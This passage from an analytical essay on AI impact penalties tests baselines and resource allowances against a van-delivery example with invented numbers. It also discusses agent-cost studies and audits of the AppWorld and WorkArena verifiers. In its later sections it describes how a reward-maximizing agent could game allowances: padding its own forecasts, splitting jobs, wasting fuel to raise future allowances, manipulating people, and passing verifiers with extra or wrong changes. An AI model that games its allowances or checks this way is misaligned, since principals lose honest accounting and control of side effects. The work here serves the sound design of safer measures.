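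Suppose two vans each set out with 20 units of fuel and come back with 12. One drove carefully into a headwind and burned eight units. The other made the same trip in still air, which took five units, and lost three more because the agent had left the filler cap off. In the two-property model used so far, whose numbers are invented, both vans end with 12 units and an intact door. (A fuller model might include the puddle on the road.)

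The deviation measure depends only on the actual state and the baseline state, so two trips that share both get the same penalty. Each of these trips gets a penalty of 16/42 when measured against the starting state, and no penalty when measured against a baseline that includes eight units of normal use. The agent gets no extra penalty for the spill in either case.

The obvious reply is that eight was the wrong figure. A careful trip in still air takes five units, so the baseline van should come back with 15. That van can reach 32 of the 42 states and the van that spilled fuel can reach 26, so the spill reduces the share of reachable states by 6/42. As with the bakery's flour, we can detect the shortfall without asking what caused it.

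But the van that met the headwind also ended with 12 units, and a fixed baseline of five charges it the same 6/42 for honest driving. The baseline has to change with the weather:

| Trip | Fuel left | Baseline: always 8 units | Baseline: always 5 units | Baseline: 5 in still air, 8 in a headwind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still air, 5 burned | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Still air, 5 burned, 3 spilled | 12 | 0 | 6/42 | 6/42 |
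| Headwind, 8 burned | 12 | 0 | 6/42 | 0 |
| Headwind, 8 burned, 3 spilled | 9 | 6/42 | 12/42 | 6/42 |

Only the penalties in the last column cover both spills and nothing else. The expected-use baseline defined earlier can produce them, because the careful policy runs in the same world as the agent, with the same headwind. A single fuel figure per route doesn't work. The model has to include wind, and someone has to know how wind affects fuel consumption. The same applies to hills, cold mornings, heavy loads and anything else that raises legitimate fuel use.

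Even the last column can miss a spill. Suppose the agent finds a sheltered road on the windy day, burns only five units, and then spills three. It returns with 12 units, as the baseline van does, and incurs no penalty because the fuel it saved offsets the fuel it spilled. Truncating state by state doesn't help, since both affect the same fuel level. This is a fault if the principal wants an agent that handles petrol carefully, but not if they only want the 12 units they expected to have left.

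A designer could include the cause in the state. Lindner and colleagues note that one can formally extend the state to include the agent's last action, and a permanent "has spilled fuel" mark would record earlier spills. The two vans would then end in different states. But under relative reachability (RR), a yes-or-no mark is crude. A careful van with 12 units can still reach 26 states with a clean record, and any spill puts all 26 out of reach, whether the agent lost three units or a few drops.

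The designer also has to think of spills in advance. Leaks, theft and an engine left running would each need their own mark, and researchers proposed impact penalties because no list of possible harms is ever complete. So the same-end-state argument is correct about the usual penalties, but getting around it by adding marks gives up part of their appeal.

### What a loss is worth

Even if we could forecast consumption perfectly, we would still have to decide how much each kind of excess matters. In the chemical plant described by Lindner and colleagues, a penalty on the mass of waste favours a little poison over a lot of something harmless. An allowance for normal waste would make this worse. Suppose the normal process releases 10 tonnes of oxygen and an alternative releases 2 tonnes of a toxic by-product (the figures are invented). If the baseline is an idle plant, the alternative is penalised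 for 2 tonnes of waste, but with an allowance of 10 tonnes it is not penalised at all.

Tracking each substance separately fixes this. The baseline then contains 10 tonnes of oxygen and no poison, so the alternative is 2 tonnes over. But a third process that releases 2 tonnes of nitrogen would also be 2 tonnes over and would receive the same penalty. Separate tracking can detect an unexpected emission, but not whether it is dangerous.

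Lindner and colleagues also consider unexpected benefits. If the plant's agent found a way to remove carbon dioxide from the air at no cost, it should do so, but an impact penalty would discourage this. Truncation would cancel that penalty only if the designer had already told the agent that less carbon dioxide is a gain.

Participants in a forum discussion of baselines disagreed about how much of this information an impact measure needs. They called it semantic structure, meaning knowledge of what the things in a state are and how people regard them. A critic pointed out that turning a living pedestrian into a dead one is bad, while turning a pigeon on the road into a pigeon in flight is fine. A defender of impact measures replied that RR and attainable utility preservation (AUP) can already distinguish these cases, because hitting the pedestrian removes many more options.

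A second critic offered a harder case, in which an agent must drive over one person, some number of pigeons, or some number of cats. People have specific views about how these compare, and it seems unlikely that a designer could reproduce them by adjusting a few constants in a formula for lost options.

The defenders mostly conceded this point. One of them separated two aims for impact measures: keeping an agent from gaining too much power and avoiding ordinary side effects. He thought a clean solution to the power problem would need no semantic structure, but a full solution to side effects would. Some side effects depend on values, as with pigeons and cats. Others are too far away to affect what the agent can do, such as a vase breaking on the other side of the planet. The other defender still wanted to use as little semantic structure as possible, but agreed that using none was unlikely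 to work.

Measuring goals instead of states brings in some of this knowledge. If an agent permanently paints a wall yellow, every state with a bare wall becomes unreachable, and RR penalizes the loss of all of them. AUP's penalty is much smaller because most goals have nothing to do with the wall. This is not much help with a hired van, since hardly any goal depends on an unscratched door but nearly all of them need fuel. A measure based on a broad set of goals would therefore penalize the scratch lightly and the petrol use heavily, when most principals would want the opposite.

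The direct remedy is to weight losses by how much they matter. Lindner and colleagues give a general form that covers RR and AUP:

$$d(s_t, s'_t) = \sum_x w_x\, f\big(V_x(s'_t) - V_x(s_t)\big)$$

Each $V_x$ measures one thing of value in a state, $w_x$ is its weight, and $f$ determines how gains and losses count. In RR each $V_x$ is the reachability of one state, so the designer can put weights on states. If states with an intact door count five times as much as states with a dented one, the penalty measured against expected use is 65/126 for a dent on the 8-unit trip and 36/126 for six wasted units. When all states count equally, these penalties are 13/42 and 12/42.

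That improvement is limited because wasting fuel also rules out states with an intact door. However much weight those states get, the penalty for the dent is never more than 13/6 times the penalty for the wasted fuel. A simpler measure drops reachability and uses one value for the number of units left and another for whether the door is intact. The penalty is then $w_{\text{door}}$ for the dent and $w_{\text{fuel}}$ for each excess unit. A principal who would rather lose 100 units than have a dented door can set $w_{\text{door}}/w_{\text{fuel}}$ to 100.

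This ratio represents what the principal cares about, and no part of it comes from the baseline. A designer can get it wrong as easily as any other reward. Lindner and colleagues consider how to specify such values an open question.

### Defaults that depend on a duty

Values also enter through the choice of baseline itself. This is clearest in a formal theory of harm that has much the same structure as a truncated impact penalty. It measures the harm of an action by how much worse off the action leaves someone than a default action would have:

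$$\text{harm} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(0,\ U(Y_{\bar a}) - U(y)\big)\big]$$

Here $y$ is what actually happened, $Y_{\bar a}$ is what would have happened under the default action $\bar a$, and $U$ measures how good an outcome is for the person. The theory has no general rule for choosing the default, so whoever measures the harm has to choose it, just as the designers of a drug trial decide whether to compare a treatment with a placebo or with another drug.

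If Alice decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs that he would have enjoyed, she has failed to benefit him, but few people would say she has harmed him, so the natural default is that she keeps the clubs. If Alice is instead a clerk in a golf shop where Bob has already paid for the clubs, the default is that she hands them over, because she is obliged to. Compared with that default, keeping them harms Bob, even though her action and his lack of clubs are the same in both cases.

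Medicine has the same pattern. If a doctor leaves a patient untreated against clinical guidelines and the patient dies, we naturally compare the outcome with what would have happened under treatment, whereas for a passing stranger with no duty of care, we compare it with no treatment. But duty doesn't always determine the default. If a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient dies of an allergic reaction to the drug, we may still want to know what harm the drug did, which requires comparing the outcome with what would have happened without it.

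For the van, two such defaults are leaving it idle and making the trip carefully. The first corresponds to the comparison with no drug, and the second to the comparison with proper treatment. Defenders of the inaction baseline say that a death that would have happened even if nobody had deployed the agent is not part of the agent's impact. That seems right for a passing stranger, but an agent that has accepted a delivery is more like the clerk.

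The fallen slate shows that the choice matters in practice. If an agent looks after a house and ignores the missing slate, rain ruins the ceiling. The same would have happened if the agent had done nothing since the start, or nothing in its last step, so neither inaction baseline penalizes the agent. An expected-use baseline does, because a careful caretaker would have replaced the slate, and the House of Lords would also hold the agent responsible. To write the caretaker's policy, however, the designer has to decide that replacing slates is part of the job, a point on which English judges disagreed for decades.

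Cause can matter even after the designer has settled the duties. Suppose the agent dents the van's door on a gatepost and is therefore late to the car park, where a branch has just fallen across its usual space. If the agent had driven carefully, the van would have been parked there and the branch would have dented its door. The door is dented in both the baseline and the actual outcome, so the agent receives no penalty for its carelessness. Philosophers call this the preemption problem. In their version, Alice robs Bob a moment before Eve would have.

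The theory of harm can handle such cases by counting only some causal routes. The comparison is then between the dented door and the intact one that a careful trip would have left, with the fact that the branch missed the van held fixed. But in other cases the indirect route ought to count, such as when someone takes a small loss on purpose to prevent a much larger one. Deciding which routes to include is again a matter of judgement.

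### Permitted changes, questions and inference

A designer might collect information about cause and value directly instead of relying on a baseline to supply it. One way is to use a whitelist, a list of permitted changes, and penalize any change that isn't on it. Some benchmarks for software agents use such lists. For the van, the list would allow the fuel level to fall and would not mention the door. It would then penalize the trip that dents the door but not the careful trip, without any forecast of fuel use. It would also leave the 14-unit detour unpenalized, because it allows any drop in fuel. To catch waste, the list would have to specify amounts as well as kinds of change.

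On his website, TurnTrout, Turner discusses another weakness of whitelisting, which he had proposed as an impact measure. A whitelisting agent can be what he calls clingy, meaning that it prevents other people's side effects as well as its own, like the agent that took the sushi off the belt. The solution is to penalize the agent only for effects it is responsible for, which Turner tried to define by working through the agent's plan turn by turn. At each turn the agent compares what follows if it acts with what follows if it doesn't. It is penalized for an effect only if the effect depends on its action and actually occurs, so an agent that pushes a vase off a table and catches it receives no penalty.

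According to Turner, this solves clinginess but allows manipulation. An agent that is never penalised for what people do can threaten someone into breaking the vase. But penalising it for everything that follows from its actions, including other people's reactions, gives it a reason to restrict what everyone else does. He could not find a value-free way to distinguish a person who breaks a vase at gunpoint from one who decides to break it after some ordinary action by the agent. He became more doubtful that any concise solution could avoid judgements about which kinds of influence are acceptable. Deciding who caused a loss may therefore require values too, which would make it hard to separate wear from damage by cause alone.

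A designer can also have the agent ask a human overseer which features of its surroundings it may change. Lindner and colleagues describe work by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, published in 2018 and 2020, in which the agent picks the questions whose answers are most informative. This matters in a house with thousands of features, but less for the van, which has only two. Asking "may I change the fuel level?" leaves the same gap as the whitelist, because a yes would also permit the fuel used on the detour.

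Lindner and colleagues suggest combining questions with an impact measure, so that a high penalty would prompt the designer to give feedback instead of directly lowering the reward. They think this could help when a good task reward conflicts with the penalty. With an expected-use baseline, the agent would drive without interruption for eight units and check with the principal before burning a ninth. The amount would then be needed only to detect when something is unusual, and a person would judge whether it matters.

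Asking takes up the principal's time. Shah and colleagues' method, which succeeded with the toy train, avoids this by inferring preferences from the state in which the agent finds the world. A van with worn tyres and unmarked doors after years of work suggests that its drivers accepted the wear but were careful with the doors. A new van with a full tank is much less informative, and might even suggest that somebody wants the tank kept full, much as the one missing battery suggested that the previous user wanted fewer batteries.

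All of these methods bring human values into a technique that many people liked because it seemed to need none. One reply is that an impact measure is worth having if it is easier to design than a system that learns everything people care about, even if the measure depends on some human values. The method used for the toy train seems to meet that standard, since it learns what is in effect an impact measure without asking anyone anything. A measure with no values in it would also have trouble. Most physical change is in heat and the position of air molecules, so a random set of goals would mostly concern those. Limiting the agent's perception to what people notice would remove the air molecules, but it might also remove a poisonous gas.

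The forum critic who compared people with pigeons and cats also pointed out that a simple signal can carry a great deal of semantic structure. If the agent's owner has a button for disapproval, the signal is a single bit, but the owner uses everything they understand about pedestrians, pigeons and cats to decide whether to press it. A measure may therefore seem simple only because someone else is supplying the judgement.

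The amount of judgement needed depends on the job. The van needs a fuel figure that varies with conditions, a way to weigh petrol use against paint damage, and a few duties such as checking the tyres. Leasing firms already publish guides that cover most of the paintwork and the duties. An agent that runs a household would need far more judgement, so it would be harder to meet the standard that specifying the allowance should be easier than learning all human values.

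## How the allowance is set, and how an agent could exploit it

Specifying an allowance for the van mostly means finding the fuel figure. So far it has been eight units, the amount a careful delivery is assumed to burn in the example. A real designer has to estimate it, and estimating too low causes a different kind of harm from estimating too high.

### What a wrong figure does to the van

The van's numbers are invented, as before. The measure is undiscounted, truncated relative reachability (RR), taken once at the end of the trip.

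| Option | Allowance of 5 | Allowance of 8 | Allowance of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: use 8 units | 6/42 | 0 | 0 |
| B: use 14 units | 18/42 | 12/42 | 4/42 |
| C: use 8 units, dent the door | 19/42 | 13/42 | 9/42 |

With an allowance of 5, the careful trip has a penalty of 6/42 before weighting, so the penalty weight β again has an upper limit. If the delivery is worth 10, the agent prefers to stay in the car park at any weight above 70. A weight of 100 worked for every job the tank allows when the forecast was right, but when the forecast is three units too low, the agent doesn't leave the car park at that weight.

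An allowance of 12 never penalizes the careful trip. But it penalizes the detour only lightly, because only two of the six wasted units now count as excess. It also lowers the penalty for the dent from 13/42 to 9/42, because the baseline van has less fuel left, as it would on a longer job, and so has fewer intact-door states to lose. An allowance of 20 would leave the baseline van with an empty tank and lower the penalty for the dent to 1/42.

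The designer can compensate with a larger β only if they know the allowance is generous. Suppose the careless trip saves time worth 9. With β at 30, the dent adds a penalty of about 9.3 under an allowance of 8, so the agent drives carefully. Under an allowance of 12, the dent adds only 6.4, so the agent dents the door. A measure that values fuel and the door separately avoids this problem, because the penalty for the dent doesn't depend on the fuel allowance.

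### Where the figure could come from

The obvious way to set the allowance is from a log of past jobs. This requires jobs similar enough to compare, and it sets the allowance too high because past jobs include waste. In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026), the median cost of 354 runs in which an agent started one line of work and discarded it was about 1.9 times that of 1,934 clean runs, with similar success. If we treat those medians as averages, an allowance based on all the runs would be about 14% above the cost of a clean run.

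Failures also inflate the average, by an amount that depends on the resource. *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026) reports that failed runs cost 1.27 times as much as successful ones but lasted 4.07 times as long, so failures would inflate a time allowance far more than a money allowance. Someone can remove the failed and wasteful runs from the log before taking the average, but they would have to separate normal from abnormal waste, as an accountant does.

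Old logs also lose their value when the set-up changes. When *GameReplica* (2026), a test in which agents rebuild video games, kept the same language model but changed the runtime (the software that connects the model to its tools), the average number of tool calls changed by a factor of about two. The unit in which the allowance is set matters too. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), four of five models used between about 75,000 and 84,000 tokens (the chunks of text that a language model reads and writes) in a typical completed run of one software task, but their costs differed by a factor of eleven. An allowance would therefore have carried over among those four models if it was set in tokens, but not if it was set in dollars.

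However, one model's token count for a task doesn't always apply to another model. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 real software problems. On the same problems, two of the models used an average of over 1.5 million more tokens than a third model.

A demonstration is closer to what an expected-use baseline is supposed to contain. For example, a careful driver makes the trip, and the designer records how much fuel it takes. The demonstrator must do the job in roughly the way the agent will, and fuel use on a single trip may not be typical if, say, the day is windy.

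In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) tested something similar, using the agent's own trial run as the demonstration. He described each of five coding tasks in twelve ways and ran one model on every version fifteen times at each of three levels of thinking effort, for a total of 2,700 runs. When he predicted the cost of one task from the other four, leaving out the descriptions that gave away the solution, the median error was 161%. A single trial run on the new task, costing 11 cents, reduced the error to 36%, and ten runs reduced it to 25%. A trial is well worth its cost if the agent will do the task many times in different settings, but if the task comes up only once, the trial run already completes it. A trial also measures what this agent uses, which is more than the job needs if the agent is wasteful.

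The principal could state a figure, but expectations are hard to elicit, and people are not very good at judging how much work a task will take an agent. Bai and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.32 between token use and experts' estimates of how long each problem would take a professional developer. Of the problems rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. Principals probably know more about some other resources, such as the fuel used by a van they own, than software managers know about tokens.

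The agent's own forecast is the easiest to obtain, but so far it has been poor. Bai and colleagues had eight models inspect the code and estimate their token use before starting work. The correlation with actual use was at most 0.39, and all eight models tended to guess too low. One model's estimate cost less than 6% as much as the job, but two others' estimates cost more than twice as much as the job. Allowances set this way would usually be too small, like the allowance of 5 that penalizes the careful trip.

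The forecast can also come from a separate program. In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained a statistical model on logs of earlier runs, and it makes its forecasts without calling a language model. They collected 11,712 runs of 240 tasks by six models. Before a run started, the program's error was on average 2.2% larger than the best rival method's. During the run, when it could use what had happened so far, its error was 27.8% smaller.

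Its main advantage at the start was that it estimated its uncertainty more realistically. On tasks that the researchers ran repeatedly, its ranges meant to contain 90% of outcomes contained 82.0%, while the agent's contained 52.7%. Its ranges were also about twice as wide as the agent's.

The allowance should not follow the forecasts made during a run, even though they improve so much, because the program predicts everything the agent will use, including what it will waste. In one of the runs that Ouyang and colleagues describe, the agent kept handling files after it had produced its answer, and the forecast rose. An allowance that rose with it would have excused the extra work. The baseline that restarts from the agent's previous step failed in the same way when it left the van's detour unpenalized.

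Updated forecasts are safer when used to decide when to stop a run. Ouyang and colleagues replayed 288 recorded runs with stopping limits based on the forecasts. With these limits, the runs used 21.3% fewer tokens than with fixed budgets, and as many reached their recorded end, but the replay did not measure whether the agent had solved the task.

### A mean or a high percentile

Even a perfect forecast of average resource use would not predict how much individual runs vary. Bai and colleagues ran each model four times on every problem. On average, the run that used the most tokens used about twice as many as the run that used the fewest, and in extreme cases up to 30 times as many. Smékal measured the spread between identical repeats as a factor of 1.34. If resource use follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about two-thirds of runs fall within that factor of the typical run. This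 is fairly consistent with the average found by Bai and colleagues, because the largest of four runs with that spread would typically use about 1.8 times as much as the smallest.

Some work varies less from run to run. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) used 19 office-style tasks, such as looking up a contact or scheduling a meeting, and describes a pattern in which repeated runs make the same sequence of tool calls with different inputs. At the other extreme, *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* mentions a model that repeated itself over 108 tool calls, which cost about ten times as much as a typical run.

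Suppose ten careful deliveries to the same address burned 6, 6, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 9, 11 and 14 units, depending on traffic and weather. The mean is 8, and nine of the ten burned 11 or less.

| Allowance | Careful trips with a penalty | Largest penalty for a careful trip | Free waste on a 6-unit day | Penalty for a dent on a 6-unit day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (the mean) | 3 in 10 | 12/42 | 2 units | 13/42 |
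| 11 (covers nine trips in ten) | 1 in 10 | 6/42 | 5 units | 10/42 |
| 14 (the maximum) | none | 0 | 8 units | 7/42 |

The choice depends largely on whether exceeding the allowance reduces the agent's reward or stops the agent altogether. If excess fuel is only penalized, the mean is tolerable, because at a moderate penalty weight the agent loses a little reward on three trips in ten and still makes every trip. A hard limit set at the mean would cancel three deliveries in ten, so a hard limit needs a high percentile. However, a high percentile gives the agent five spare units on an easy day and lowers the penalty for the dent.

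Smékal's results suggest that an allowance for a language-model agent would have to be about 1.46 times the typical resource use to cover nine runs in ten, given a spread of 1.34 and the same assumption about the curve. For a van that typically burns 8 units, that is just under the generous allowance of 12 in the first table.

That calculation assumes the designer knows the typical resource use. When Smékal predicted it for a new task from one trial run, he had to multiply the prediction by 1.9 to cover the average use in nine settings out of ten. The same multiplier would give the van an allowance of about 15 units. The 14-unit detour would then incur no penalty, and a dent would incur a penalty of 6/42.

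### Adjusting the figure to the job

A better way to handle variation is to adjust the allowance for some of its causes, such as distance. Accountants do something similar with a flexible budget, which they recalculate for the amount of work actually done. The van might get 2 units for each job plus 1 for every 10 km, so its allowance would be 8 units for a 60 km delivery and 14 for a 120 km delivery.

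The allowance must be based on the length of a sensible route to the address. If the designer uses the distance driven instead, an agent can get a larger allowance by wasting fuel, for example by taking a 120 km route to an address 60 km away. More generally, the allowance should depend only on things the agent can't change, such as the address, the load and the wind.

The same applies to software agents. When Smékal cut a full description of a task down to a short user story, the average cost rose by 29.7%, with increases from 13% on one task to 115% on another. Raising thinking effort from the lowest level to the highest increased the typical cost of a run from about 12 cents to 56. An allowance could take both into account if the principal writes the description and sets the effort. An agent that sets its own effort would be choosing its own allowance. Smékal also found that the spread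 between repeated runs grows almost in proportion to the cost, so the safety margin should be a percentage rather than a fixed number of tokens.

Some electricity companies pay customers for using less than a baseline, so they have tried for years to estimate expected use. Todd, Cappers and colleagues report in *Spillover as a Cause of Bias in Baseline Evaluation Methods* that even the best method in use for households, which takes some of the customer's highest-use days and corrects for the weather, is biased.

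### No reason to save

The errors described so far were unintentional, but an agent that maximizes its reward will also respond to how the allowance works. The incentives below follow from the arithmetic in the van example. The evidence about people and firms is only an analogy for what an AI agent would do.

The agent loses no reward for using fuel below the allowance. With an allowance of 12, it would burn four extra units by driving faster if that saved time worth even 0.1. The designer can correct this by deducting a small amount of reward for every unit used, separately from the impact penalty. At 0.1 per unit, a careful delivery loses 0.8 out of a reward of 10, four extra units lose another 0.4, and the agent again has a reason to look for a 7-unit route. Because the deduction is separate from β, the designer can raise β to prevent dents without increasing the deduction for fuel. The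 drawback is that the agent will refuse any 8-unit job worth less than 0.8, which is sensible only if the deduction reflects what fuel is worth to the principal. Fuel has a market price that can guide the designer, but many other resources don't.

This problem is worse for government departments when they lose any money they haven't spent by the end of the year. Jeffrey Liebman and Neale Mahoney studied US federal procurement to see whether this leads to wasteful purchases, and recommended letting agencies roll unspent money over into the next year. Chicago Booth reports that they thought this would work only if Congress didn't take the saved money or cut later budgets in response. They accepted that rollovers would give Congress less control and that officials might put off spending.

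The analogy is loose, because a department gets something for its money, whereas the van's agent gains nothing from burning fuel for its own sake. But the designer could apply the same remedy and let the agent carry unused fuel allowance over to later trips, which would help with the variation between trips. The agent could also waste what it had saved. After saving one unit on each of six trips, for example, it could take the 14-unit detour without a penalty. The designer would also have to restrict the savings to fuel, since under a total allowance the agent could use saved fuel to offset a dent.

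### Padding the forecast

If the agent's own forecast sets the allowance, the agent has an incentive to forecast as much resource use as it can. *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) starts from the same difficulty in central planning, where a firm usually knows more than the planner about what it can produce. The models that Bai and colleagues tested guessed too low, but this is only weak evidence that agents won't inflate their forecasts, because those models had no incentive to guess high.

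Under RR, an agent gains from padding its fuel forecast mainly because this reduces the penalty for a dent. Suppose β = 21, so that each excess unit adds a penalty of 1, and the careless trip saves time worth 4. If the agent honestly forecasts 8 units, the dent adds a penalty of 6.5, so it drives carefully. If it forecasts 20, the dent adds only 0.5, so it drives carelessly.

The designer could penalize every unit forecast, whether or not the agent uses it. At 0.15 per unit, a forecast of 20 incurs a penalty of 3, or 3.5 with the dent. An agent that forecasts honestly and delivers carefully incurs 1.2. The difference of 2.3 is less than the 4 the agent gains by being careless, so it still pads its forecast and dents the door. A penalty of 0.3 per unit is just enough to reverse this, but every careful delivery then incurs 2.4, and the designer is once again penalizing fuel that the job needs.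 Giving the door its own value would be better, because padding could then hide only wasted fuel.

An agent can't pad an estimate that comes from outside it. Such an estimate requires logs from jobs similar to the new one, and it leaves out anything the agent knows about the job that the forecaster doesn't. The results from Ouyang and colleagues suggest that this loses little accuracy at present, since their program's predictions before the start of a job were about as accurate as those of the best rival method. The loss may grow if agents become better at predicting their own work.

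### Splitting the job

If an agent gets an allowance for each trip, it has an incentive to make extra trips. Suppose the whole load fits in the van, but the agent takes half at a time. It burns 16 units instead of 8, and two allowances of 8 cover all 16. The baseline van now finishes with 4 units, so the penalty for a dent on the way is 5/42 instead of 13/42. An agent that delegates work could similarly benefit from using extra agents if each had its own budget.

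The remedy is to tie the allowance to the outcome, giving 8 units for delivering the whole load to the right address, however many trips that takes. Someone has to define the outcome in advance and decide who bears the cost of a second trip that is nobody's fault, such as when the customer was out.

Failed jobs are another problem. If the agent gets its allowance only when it succeeds, it takes the full penalty for the fuel it burned on a delivery it couldn't complete. This gives it a reason to give up early on a hopeless job, which would be an improvement for some current models. Bai and colleagues found that one model used about 2 million more tokens on problems every model failed than on problems every model solved, and they suggest that models lack a reliable way to recognize an unsolvable task and stop. But the agent would have the same reason to turn down difficult jobs that it could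 have finished.

### Using more now to get more later

When past jobs set the next allowance, an agent can be penalized later for using less now. Suppose each trip's allowance is the fuel burned on the trip before. Today's allowance is 8, but the road is clear and the delivery needs only 6. If the agent uses 6, its next allowance is 6, and if tomorrow's trip needs 8, the two excess units will incur a penalty of 2 at β = 21. The agent does better to burn two extra units today, which it can do without penalty. Adding a penalty of 0.1 per unit of fuel doesn't change this, because the two wasted units would add only 0.2. The incentive to waste fuel disappears if the agent's reward covers only the current trip.

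The van's agent would burn fuel to keep its allowance high, whereas a factory may hold back output to keep its targets low. Economists call the factory's case the ratchet effect. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, called the use of current performance in setting future targets "an almost universal feature of economic planning". An enterprise that does well earns a reward now but faces a harder target later. Bhaskar, in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*, gives the Soviet factory as the classic example, where a manager who met the plan faced a higher target in later years and so had less reason to make an effort.

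Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, ran an experiment in which firms could respond to high output by demanding more or cutting pay. They found substantial ratchet effects, which almost vanished when they introduced competition in the labour market. Evidence from real companies is harder to interpret because, according to Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2020) in *The Ratchet Effect*, the tests in earlier studies could indicate a ratchet effect where there was none.

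Electricity programmes that reward customers for using less than a baseline offer a closer parallel. *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013), from the US energy regulator FERC, describes a paper mill in Rumford, Maine, that took part in one run by a New England grid operator. The mill normally generated nearly all its own power. During the five days in 2007 when the operator measured its baseline, the mill cut its generation by 30 to 40 megawatts and bought electricity instead, at an extra cost of about $120,000. It then resumed normal generation and for over six months claimed the difference as a reduction. It received $2.8 million for reductions that never happened. The mill admitted these facts but neither admitted nor denied fraud.

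*Residential Customer Response to Real-time Pricing* reports a 2005 household experiment in Anaheim, California, that had a milder version of the same problem. Some of the 123 customers could earn rebates for using less than a reference level at peak hours on certain days. On those days, the customers who could earn rebates used 12% less than the comparison group. But the reductions that earned rebates were almost seven times the estimated real reductions, which suggests the reference level was too high. Much of the 12% was also a drop from higher use on ordinary days. Customers deliberately raising their reference level would produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove that they did so.

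The mill and the households had a stronger motive to inflate their baselines than the van's agent, because they received money for every unit below the baseline. Under truncation, the agent gains nothing by staying below its allowance, so a raised allowance only hides later waste and reduces the penalty for damage. If the designer encourages thrift by letting the agent keep credit for what it doesn't use, the agent has much the same motive as the mill to inflate its baseline.

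The designer can fix the allowance in advance and promise not to revise it. This removes the ratchet, but the allowance goes out of date whenever the van, the roads or the agent's software changes. The agent also gains more by manipulating the first measurement. The Rumford mill's baseline stayed fixed as long as the operator accepted the mill's daily offers to cut use, so five days of false readings distorted the baseline for half a year.

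The designer can instead base each van's allowance on what other vans used, if the fleet does comparable work. In a fleet of a hundred, an agent that wastes two units then raises the average by only 0.02. This protects less if copies of the same agent drive all the vans, because each copy faces the same choice, and if they all waste two units, the average rises by two.

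## Whether expected changes can be listed in advance: tests on software agents

Setting a fuel allowance means forecasting one number, but many jobs change several things. A principal who asks an agent to book a meeting expects a new calendar entry, a few invitations, and probably nothing else. To set an expected-use baseline for that job, somebody has to list those changes before the agent starts. People who build benchmarks for software agents already do this, because they need a verifier, a program that checks whether an agent has done its task properly.

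A correct run makes the changes the task calls for and leaves everything else as it was. Computer scientists call the first condition the postcondition and the second the frame condition, so a side effect is a violation of the frame condition. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) uses these terms to examine how the two benchmarks grade agents.

### How AppWorld checks a task

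AppWorld simulates nine everyday apps, which an agent operates through their programming interfaces (APIs). In one task, the agent has to send a payment request to each coworker who hasn't yet paid their share of a work dinner. When the agent finishes, AppWorld tests the differences between the database before and after the run.

The tests check which database tables have changed. New entries in the payment requests table are expected, but AppWorld treats a change to an unrelated table as collateral damage and fails the run. In the payment requests table, the tests check that the agent hasn't edited or deleted any existing request and that each new request matches the amount its receiver owes.

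In the benchmark's own solution, the agent sends three requests. A starting-state baseline would count all three as side effects, just as it counts the van's fuel. The requests pass AppWorld's tests because the task writer listed them in advance. Listing them takes fairly little work, since AppWorld builds three tasks from the same template, with different diners and amounts.

### WorkArena and Agent-Diff

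*WorkArena* (Drouin, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) tests agents that work through a web browser. Its 33 tasks take place on ServiceNow, a platform on which companies run IT support and other internal services. For a form-filling task, the verifier compares the values in the record the agent created with the expected ones. For a catalogue order, it checks that the items and quantities are correct. A later version, *WorkArena++* (2024), inspects the database and any page the agent has open.

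WorkArena's verifier therefore starts with the expected changes, whereas *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) starts with the changes that occurred and requires the list of expected changes to account for all of them. It runs copies of Slack (messages), Box (files), Linear (project management) and Google Calendar. A program saves every table before and after the task and sorts the differences into records added, deleted and altered.

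Each entry in a task's list gives the type of change, the table it affects, the values it should have, and how many such changes to expect. A second list names fields to ignore, such as the time of the last update. The agent fails the task if it makes any change that neither list covers. In one task, the agent has to delete a misfiled document about Argentina's economic crisis and add a tag to the correctly filed copy. The list needs an entry for the deletion and one for the tag, and an agent that also renamed a folder would fail.

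Pysklo and colleagues produced 224 tasks this way. Language models drafted the requests and the lists, and people checked that each task was possible. The best of nine models passed 76% of the tasks, so most of the lists are not too strict for a competent agent.

These lists are easier to write than they would be in a real office, for two reasons. First, nobody else uses the copied services during a run, so every difference comes from the agent. In an office, a colleague might move a meeting during the run and add a change that the list doesn't cover. Second, the task's author controls the starting data. In one calendar task, the agent has to find out when a guest is free on Saturday evening and book an event for that time. The author can work out the right time from the data, but a real principal would have to do much of the agent's work to know it.

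### An audit of the verifiers

Abrich, whose company develops tools for checking what automated actions did, tested AppWorld's and WorkArena's verifiers by editing correct runs by hand so that the agent left something out, entered a wrong value, or did something extra. He ran each edited version through the benchmark's normal actions, used a separate check to see what had changed, and then had the original verifier grade it. He counted a confirmed false positive when the verifier passed a run that the separate check had shown to be wrong.

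For AppWorld he used 48 tasks from 16 templates, and the extra action always repeated the run's last change. The verifier passed 39 of the 48 edited runs. In 33 of these, the repeat added nothing that the separate check could count, so he left those runs unconfirmed. The other 6 were false positives, covering all three tasks in each of two templates. The tests for those templates checked what kind of record the agent had added but not how many. A whitelist that permits any drop in fuel has the same gap, which would let the van take its 14-unit detour.

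In WorkArena, the extra action was to fill in a form field that the task hadn't mentioned. When the verifier ran only once, after the agent had submitted the form, it passed all 36 edited runs for which Abrich had complete evidence. Another 48 scheduled comparisons had technical problems and were not counted. WorkArena checks for extra fields, but the evidence it stores in the web page is usually gone by the time of grading. In a further test, the verifier ran after every field and caught the extra field in 16 of 24 runs.

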